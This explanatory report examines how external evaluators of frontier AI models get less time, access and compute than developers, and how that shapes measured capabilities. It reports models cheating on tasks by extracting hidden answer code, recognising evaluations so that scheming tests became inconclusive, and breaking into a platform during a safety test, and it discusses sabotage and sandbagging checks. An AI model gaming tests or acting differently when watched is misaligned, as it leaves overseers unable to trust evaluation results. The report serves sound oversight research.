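# The gap in elicitation resources between AI developers and external testers

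## Who tests frontier models before release, and what elicitation means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. For example, they check whether a model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out AI research with little human help. Outside organisations often test the same models, usually with less time, less computing power, fewer versions of each model and less information about it.

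OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, is a well-documented case. OpenAI had its own benchmark scores, its monitoring of the model's use inside the company and a record of incidents from that use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the model through an API (an interface for sending it queries from other software), a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, answers to a questionnaire and OpenAI's accounts of the incidents. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the figures varied so much that it considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

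Such shortages can change what a tester measures, and therefore what an outside finding can confirm or refute. The extent of this effect determines whether external testing, as practised in 2025 and 2026, is an independent check on the developer or a spot audit of a few points that the developer has opened for inspection. Developers acknowledge the problem. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands.

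### What elicitation means

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. It matters because a model has no single level of performance that a tester can simply read off: it may fail with one prompt and succeed with another. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists five methods:

- rewording the prompt
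- adjusting settings such as temperature, which trades predictability against variety in the output
- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a narrow set of tasks
- getting around the safeguards that block certain answers
- scaffolding, which means building software around the model that gives it tools, files or repeated attempts.

A score depends on both the model and the effort spent on eliciting its capabilities. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what the model could do with better elicitation. For example, if an outside tester gets a model to solve 40% of a set of tasks, the developer's team gets 60%, and the best possible set-up would get 70%, the outsider's elicitation gap is 30 points and the developer's is 10. In practice, nobody knows the best possible score. Only the 20-point difference between the two teams is visible,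 and only if the developer shares its score and both teams ran the same tasks. AISI acknowledges that its own methods are far from the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could reach.

A model's success on a test therefore shows more about its abilities than a failure does. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI set several OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network that had taken AISI five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its public guardrails, can break into a network of that kind. GPT-5.6 Sol may lack the skill, or it might have succeeded with a different scaffold or a larger budget. AISI stressed that its results show minimum capabilities, not upper limits.

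A success can also mislead if the model did not really do the task. Testers who tune their prompts on the tasks they later score will overestimate the model, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Models also cheat, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sometimes elicitation produces no usable result. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not produce meaningful results because the model's evaluation awareness (its recognition that it was being tested) was too high. The essay also describes an experimental scaffold with which the model reached a 427-fold speed-up on a task whose threshold was 100-fold. These were different tests, so comparing them does not measure an elicitation gap. But the internal team had other evidence when one test failed. Anthropic's *Claude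 Opus 4.6 system card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, includes investigations of sabotage capability, reward hacking and evaluation awareness itself.

### The testers and how they started

Internal evaluation teams are the developer's own staff. They can test a model throughout its training, and they usually know best how to get results from it.

Among the external testers, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) focuses on what models can do on their own in long software and research tasks. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, for autonomy and for the strength of safeguards. Its American counterpart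 is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. UK AISI had begun joint testing with that earlier institute. The companies decide who gets access, at least among private evaluators, and experts cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* regard this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

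In the first half of 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes these exercises as informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement. Some people took them for audits, a term METR later rejected. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform the release decision.

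ARC also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. According to the GPT-4 system card, which METR quotes, ARC could not fine-tune the model, which weakened its elicitation. ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would need both the final version and ARC's own fine-tuning.

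In 2024 critics complained that developers hardly used external evaluators, and that METR appeared to have had no special access since earlier pilots. The complaint was slightly too broad, since Google had let outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. Access had widened a good deal by early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

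### How a pre-deployment test runs

A pre-deployment test starts with an agreement on confidentiality. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. AISI assigns a code name to each main company and another to each testing exercise, and restricts information to named lists of staff. Testers also have secrets to protect, so AISI asks for arrangements such as a guarantee that the developer will not log its test questions. Before AISI receives the model, its staff "preregister" their work by writing down and approving the methods, scoring, elicitation protocol and the form the claims will take. They leave the final prompts and settings open because they can only find them by working with the model.

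The developer then supplies a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. An early checkpoint leaves more time for testing than the final one but may differ from the model that the public gets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that external tests often took place on the final checkpoint shortly before release, although some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final one and are available sooner, but it says that how similar a proxy has to be is an open scientific question. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a second version that METR calls "railfree".

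Testers next connect the model to a scaffold, also called a harness, and adjust prompts and tools until it works properly. At this stage, AISI wants regular technical discussions with the developer's staff about elicitation techniques and the developer's internal results, so that it can calibrate its own results against them. The choice of tasks matters as much as the scaffold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a test that OpenAI built. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes attacks on simulated software projects in a different test, so the 29.2% figure does not refute OpenAI's 0%.

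During the runs, AISI plans to work through three tiers of testing. The first consists of automated tests, which cover many areas within a few days but give little confidence that they have revealed the model's full capabilities. If the results are concerning or surprising, testers move on to manual elicitation and some expert probing. The top tier adds full expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model or try to get harmful help from it, and sometimes studies of whether people perform a task better with the model than without it. The weakness of this plan is that if the automated tests miss a capability, testers won't start the more thorough ones. AISI lists such false negatives among its unsolved problems.

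The analysis can change a result as much as the runs do. METR expresses its main measurement as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR therefore worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
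|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is very wide. More runs of the same kind would not have shown which row's estimate to trust.

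The developer usually reviews the tester's text before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Later terms are more explicit but can still restrict what testers publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reviews a company's research rather than a single model before release, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had taken place. Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

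External test results appear in a post by the tester, a passage in the developer's system card, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about fifty pages on alignment and monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour), and about three of those pages cover external tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but the card gives far more information about the internal tests than about the external ones.

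### Kinds and levels of access

"External testing" can thus mean very different things, and until recently testers and companies had no common vocabulary for the differences. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed one in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate three aspects of access: model access, model information and time.

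There are three levels of model access. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the outputs. This can include access to several checkpoints, the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before its answer) and a helpful-only model, a variant not trained to refuse harmful requests. The tester may also be able to switch off classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. All the model access METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box in this sense.

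Grey-box access also lets the tester fine-tune the model on their own data or see some of its internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token (word fragment). White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals. They can read and change activations (the values the model computes on the way to an answer), use gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output), and fine-tune the model towards any objective.

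Deeper access helps testers detect rare behavior that sampling can miss. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a hundred tries on average, a black-box tester who asks a hundred times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100). A tester with access to log-probabilities can compute the probability of that exact answer without waiting for the model to produce it. Developers have a reason to be cautious about sharing log-probabilities, because they can also help an outsider work out the model's size and architecture.

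Model information covers training data, the deployed system's configuration, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. A developer might, for instance, give only yes-or-no assurances about its internal evaluation results, describe its evaluation methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into Access Levels, which they match to three standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Each level includes what the one below it provides.

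| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only variants, chain of thought and classifiers on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, classifier responses | White-box: full activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to classifiers |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
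| Deployed system | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Architecture of the agent scaffold |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The levels are descriptive and rest on public information, so they may misstate what companies grant in private. Charnock and colleagues add that the Code is open to interpretation. Their scheme also has no separate entry for the tester's computing budget or the right to publish, both of which matter to a result.

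One kind of access cannot simply replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has seen all the training data. Extra documents are of little use to a tester with no time to read them. Practice was also furthest from the scheme on time. AL1, the lowest level, calls for at least 20 business days, but the external testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

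## How many days outside testers get

Few outside testers have had 20 business days with a model before its release. Published figures can refer either to the time between a tester's first access and the release or to the time the tester spent testing. METR, for instance, received OpenAI's o1-preview nine days before its release in September 2024 and tested it for six days.

### Documented access windows

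miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures for models up to GPT-5.5. The list comes from research by Claude Opus 4.6, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected, and miclchen advises readers to consult the original documents. For three models it agrees with those documents: OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, METR's report on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The rows that name only miclchen as a source are less certain. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

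| Model and release | Tester | First access to release | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | about a week for most of the work | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | miclchen |
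| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | two weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | less than a week | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | – | less than a week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | one week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
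| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | one week each for biology and cyber | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days | – | Anthropic, miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | miclchen |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days are three weeks. GPT-5 has the longest window in the table. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, but it is unclear whether its access lasted until the model's release.

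These models may not be representative of the industry. Many developers arranged outside tests without publishing how long they lasted, and those tests could have been longer or shorter. Some earlier exercises seem to have run longer. OpenAI gave outside red-teamers various versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, although miclchen notes that nobody has stated how long each person had access.

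In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from some testers that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The testers gave no dates, so readers can't check the complaint against the table. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testing windows are short and API access is limited because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

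Appendix 3.4 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as quoted by miclchen. The word "most" allows exceptions, so a shorter test does not automatically fall short of the Code. The AEF-1 standard, also from 2025, uses the same number for substantially novel systems. No test in the table clearly lasted 20 working days. The GPT-5 test comes closest because its four weeks contained 20 weekdays, but METR's three weeks of work come to about 15. The tests from early 2025 and before also predate the Code.

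### Where the days go

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly two weeks can disappear. METR published a log for November 2025:

- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: METR received a version that showed the model's reasoning. It also sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained the model and what the model could do inside the company.
- 7 November: METR received a second checkpoint.
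- 10 November: OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- 11 November: METR learned that the second checkpoint would count as the final one.
- 12 November: METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

METR collected the published results after the bug notice, except where it says that a result came from an early checkpoint. The preliminary report came out two days after the notice.

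OpenAI's interface lacked a setting for generating several responses at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR allowed for this with the largest token budget it had ever used.

Next, METR had to work out which failures were caused by the model rather than by flawed tasks. Its staff reviewed failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which required tools the model didn't have or gave ambiguous instructions. Excluding these tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main estimate because it had looked for flaws only in failed runs, which biases the correction upwards.

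METR also had to check the successful runs. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them by hand. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

Rushed testers will therefore underestimate the model if they miss broken tasks, and may overestimate it if they don't read successful runs. In this case, neither correction would have changed METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk. Both were also small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

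Some of the work remained incomplete. METR tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own Codex. They seemed to perform worse than METR's usual scaffold, but infrastructure problems prevented METR from running them on exactly the same tasks. METR also checked the model's visible reasoning in only 81 transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and hoped to cover all its main runs in future evaluations.

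### What drops out of shorter tests

The documented cases give a rough idea of what testers can do in 3, 7 and 20 working days. How much a tester can do in that time depends on how many staff it has and how much of its software already works with the developer's models.

Testers can run tests they have already built in three working days. UK AISI had that long with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It used scenarios in which the model could sabotage AI safety research inside a company, and compared the results with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to its summary, which Anthropic published, AISI found no sabotage. The new model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5.

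AISI warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, had tested only one kind of sabotage and could have missed very rare behaviour. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that three days are enough only for limited automated tests. That is slightly too harsh, because AISI also analysed the reasons the model gave for refusing. But three days leave little time to adapt a scaffold, and a tester that received a bug notice like METR's could lose most of its results.

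With about seven working days, testers can also fix some early faults, read a sample of transcripts and have experts probe the model. In a one-week window for cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI gave the model hundreds of challenges and ran probing sessions that lasted several days. The work uncovered new vulnerabilities in real software, and those findings are valid however short the test was.

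It takes longer to show that a model lacks a skill than to show that it has one. In its 7 days with GPT-4.5, METR ran what it called quick experiments, using a scaffold optimised for o1. The results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1, in line with the scores OpenAI had shared. After its short test of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, METR reported that the two models had not outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". Testers with this little time often can't fit the scaffold to the model, repeat the tests on a changed checkpoint or design new tests.

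Twenty working days would have given METR more time in November 2025 for re-runs and a like-for-like comparison of scaffolds. A tester could also run a small new experiment if the early results raised questions. Studies with human participants would still be difficult. In one trial for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology up to 20 hours over three days to write reports, which several experts then graded. The writing alone took as long as UK AISI's entire test. Large new test environments, such as AISI's simulated company network, would take more than 20 days to build.

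### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another on Monday, 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, 5 February. Anthropic does not state how long Apollo had access. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than the twelve days between the first checkpoint and the release. Apollo had at most eight working days with the second checkpoint before the release.

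Apollo tests for scheming by creating situations in which scheming would help the model reach its goal. According to OpenAI, Apollo instructed GPT-4.5 to pursue a goal at all costs and made scheming the most effective way to reach it. Such a test is informative only if the model acts roughly as it would in real use. In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently wrote that it was being evaluated. It may have behaved well because it was well aligned, or only because it had recognised the test.

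Apollo believed it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it wrote with Anthropic, Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Even with a 20-day window, Apollo might not have produced an assessment. After the release, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said the company was still working on measures more robust to evaluation awareness, according to thezvi. The extra time would at least have given Apollo a chance to try some new experiments.

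UK AISI faced a similar problem but published its results, with a warning that evaluation awareness complicated them. In its scenarios, the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for the two older models. But when AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, more often than either older model. AISI could publish with this warning because it was only asking whether the model sabotaged safety research in a particular set of scenarios, while Apollo would have had to say something about the model's alignment in general.

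Anthropic reported that the work with Apollo had been inconclusive and said it remained interested in external testing with Apollo and others. thezvi worries that this interest extends only to tests that fit into three days. The release at least shows that Anthropic did not require an assessment from Apollo before going ahead.

### How much time the developer has

OpenAI ran automated tests throughout GPT-4.5's training and on early checkpoints, then ran a final set on the launched model. It also tried custom scaffolds and prompts where relevant. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, including helpful-only ones, and its staff improved their prompts by studying the failures. Developers' staff can often fix a broken test in time for the next snapshot, but an outside tester with a single week may not get a chance to test again.

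Developers' own staff can run short of time too. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results, and says it did so "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use such work to distort its own test results. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that staff on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It also left out 3 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public cybersecurity benchmark, partly because of timing constraints.

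Time limits may even have affected a result that Anthropic used in its release decision. In a series of trials, PhD-level experts used a Claude model to help them write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Each round tested a different model and also gave the participants a different number of days:

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
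| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Participants with more days did better in every comparison, so we cannot tell from these averages whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5 or its users did worse because they had one less day. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial conditions may explain some of the difference, but in its summary of biological risks it still describes Opus 4.6 as slightly less helpful. The main conclusion holds either way, because all three groups made far more than 1.8 critical errors, Anthropic's threshold for concern.

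### When the checkpoint changes

A drawback of longer access is that testers may start on an early checkpoint that differs from the released model. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that tests of an updated version might produce different findings.

OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, tested a version called o3-preview in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the o3 released the following April was a different model. The April model could handle images but had less computing power available when answering. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not directly train the public model on that dataset. The December results could therefore overstate the public o3's abilities.

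Smaller changes can also matter. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. To be cautious, it included every snapshot's scores in its final capabilities assessment.

Anthropic had the same problem with its own slow studies, so it ran expert red-teaming and the trials with human participants on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It then compared automated test scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model in the relevant areas. Outside testers could similarly do the slow work on an early checkpoint and keep the last few days for a quick re-run on the final one.

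METR has already used an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to find broken tasks and to run three of its five attempts at each of two long projects, which it graded by hand. UK AISI tested an earlier version of Claude Opus 4.6 and later found that its conclusions seemed to apply to the final model too.

A quick re-run is more reassuring about capabilities than about alignment. Late training could make a model more or less deceptive while its scores on automated capability tests barely change. Testers who look for scheming therefore need to spend a larger share of their time on the final checkpoint.

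An incident in July 2026 supports Apollo's objection to testing only the final checkpoint. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. An outside test that began in the last week before a release would have come too late to warn of such an attack.

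## How compute and rate limits change the result

What a tester can do in a few days also depends on how much it can run the model, which evaluators measure in tokens. A token budget limits how many tokens the model can use in one attempt at a task, usually counting both what it reads and what it writes. A rate limit limits how many tokens the tester can use per minute across all attempts. If either is too low, a test may miss things the model can do.

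### Longer attempts

A model working on a long task runs a command, reads the result, decides what to do next and repeats this many times. Each step uses tokens, and so does recovering from a mistake. If the token budget runs out, the attempt counts as a failure even if the model was close to finishing.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any model has needed to solve it, using 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but a fixed budget will generally cut off the longest tasks first, which lowers the estimated time horizon.

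Extra tokens used to make little difference, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from errors. This changed with models from around November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and added a tool that condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, although AISI ran too few attempts to estimate the true rates precisely.

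Two teams with different token budgets can therefore get very different scores. In an illustration by AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of just over 5 percentage points each time the budget doubles. At that rate, a tester with a tenth of the developer's budget would score about 18 points lower, even with the same model, tasks and software.

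Larger token budgets also greatly increase time horizons. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of cyber task that the most capable models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it may exceed the length of any task AISI has tested. The longest task in this set was 12 hours, according to an earlier post.

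AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for some purposes. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit makes results comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed too often to calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. A low budget can therefore be useful for comparing models even though it understates what they can do.

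### Where the gains level off

More tokens don't always raise scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each condition. They counted a model's score as levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range.

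| Benchmark | Largest budget per attempt | Average gain beyond the usual published budget | Still rising at the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 50 million | – | Yes, for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (AISI's network range) | 100 million | – | For three of five models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 1.3 points, from 7.3 million | Yes, for all six models |
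| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 0.3 points, from 16 million | For some models |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 11.7 points, from 1 million | Mostly for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 11.9 points, from 64,000 | For some models |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 0.3 points, from 16,000 | No |

The TerminalBench gain looks small partly because 10 million tokens is not much more than 7.3 million. The FrontierMath average covers only 12 problems, and results varied widely between models. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget, so an outside tester with a small budget would lose little there.

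*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, also found that performance levels off at some number of tokens for models from every release period, though that number has grown over time. Once a tester's budget reaches that point, a developer gains little further advantage from a larger one. The tester can only confirm that it has reached this point by testing at several budgets, which uses even more tokens. The point may also move if the tester improves the scaffold.

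### Attempts at the network range

A tester who makes only a few attempts can miss a model's ability to complete a task, as results on The Last Ones show. This test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

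If the true success rate is 30%, a tester who makes three attempts has a 34% (0.7³) chance of seeing no successes. With ten attempts, the chance falls to 3%. A tester with time for only three attempts could easily have reported that the model couldn't finish the range. At 95% confidence, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and ten failures with a rate of up to 26%.

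Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45%, a difference at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. The results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of an improvement, because the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one could not complete it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used a separate set of simulated networks, also found large differences between repeated runs of the same system.

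Counting completed steps makes a small number of attempts more informative. A tester who saw three failed attempts each reach step 22 would at least have a warning that the model was getting close.

Many short attempts can't replace a few long ones on this range. No model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore probably all have failed, while a single attempt with all 100 million had roughly a 30% chance of success. In the broader tests by McFadyen and colleagues, splitting a budget among separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks where the model works in a persistent environment.

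The limit of 100 million tokens may have held back the first checkpoint, which was still making progress when it ran out. The newer checkpoint's results levelled off within that budget, at a high average number of steps but short of all 32. So 100 million tokens may have been enough to show what the newer checkpoint could do with AISI's scaffold, but a tester who had only the first checkpoint couldn't have known this.

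### pass@k and independent attempts

The general measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. It comes from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. If p is the probability of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 30%, pass@3 is 66% and pass@10 is 97%.

In practice, testers don't know p. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the usual estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimated pass@3 of 1 − 35/120, or 71%. This differs slightly from the 66% obtained by treating 30% as the exact success rate, because the estimate is based on every possible group of three among the ten attempts.

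Attempts aren't independent if they share a cause of failure, such as a broken tool or an overloaded server. A tester may learn no more from ten attempts with the same broken tool than from one. Attempts also aren't independent if the model can learn from earlier ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers within the same attempt. This raised the success rate by 25 points when they told the models whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't.

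Applying the formula to an average success rate across tasks of different difficulty also overestimates how many tasks a model will eventually solve. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that this happens even if the attempts at each task are independent. Suppose a model has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 97% of the tasks within ten attempts, but it will actually solve about 50%. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that either uneven difficulty or correlated attempts can explain why success rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts.

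To predict the results of many attempts from only a few, testers must assume something about how difficulty varies between tasks. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task generally can't determine pass@k for any k larger than n, however many tasks the test contains. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted curves to the results of repeated attempts to forecast the results of more attempts.

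They also examined public data with 10,000 attempts per problem and asked what a tester could have concluded from only 16 attempts per problem. In the four sets of results they chose, the highest failure rate after 1,000 attempts that was consistent with those 16 was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. An outside tester who makes five attempts at each of 200 tasks may therefore get a good estimate of the average success rate but learn little about how an attacker would fare with a thousand attempts.

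### Rate limits and shared endpoints

Tests with long attempts and many repeats quickly reach the rate limit. A hypothetical tester has 200 tasks, makes five attempts at each and uses 10 million tokens per attempt, so the test needs 200 × 5 × 10 million = 10 billion tokens. At a limit of 2 million tokens per minute, this takes 5,000 minutes, or about 3.5 days. If the tester shares that limit with another who uses half of it, the test takes twice as long.

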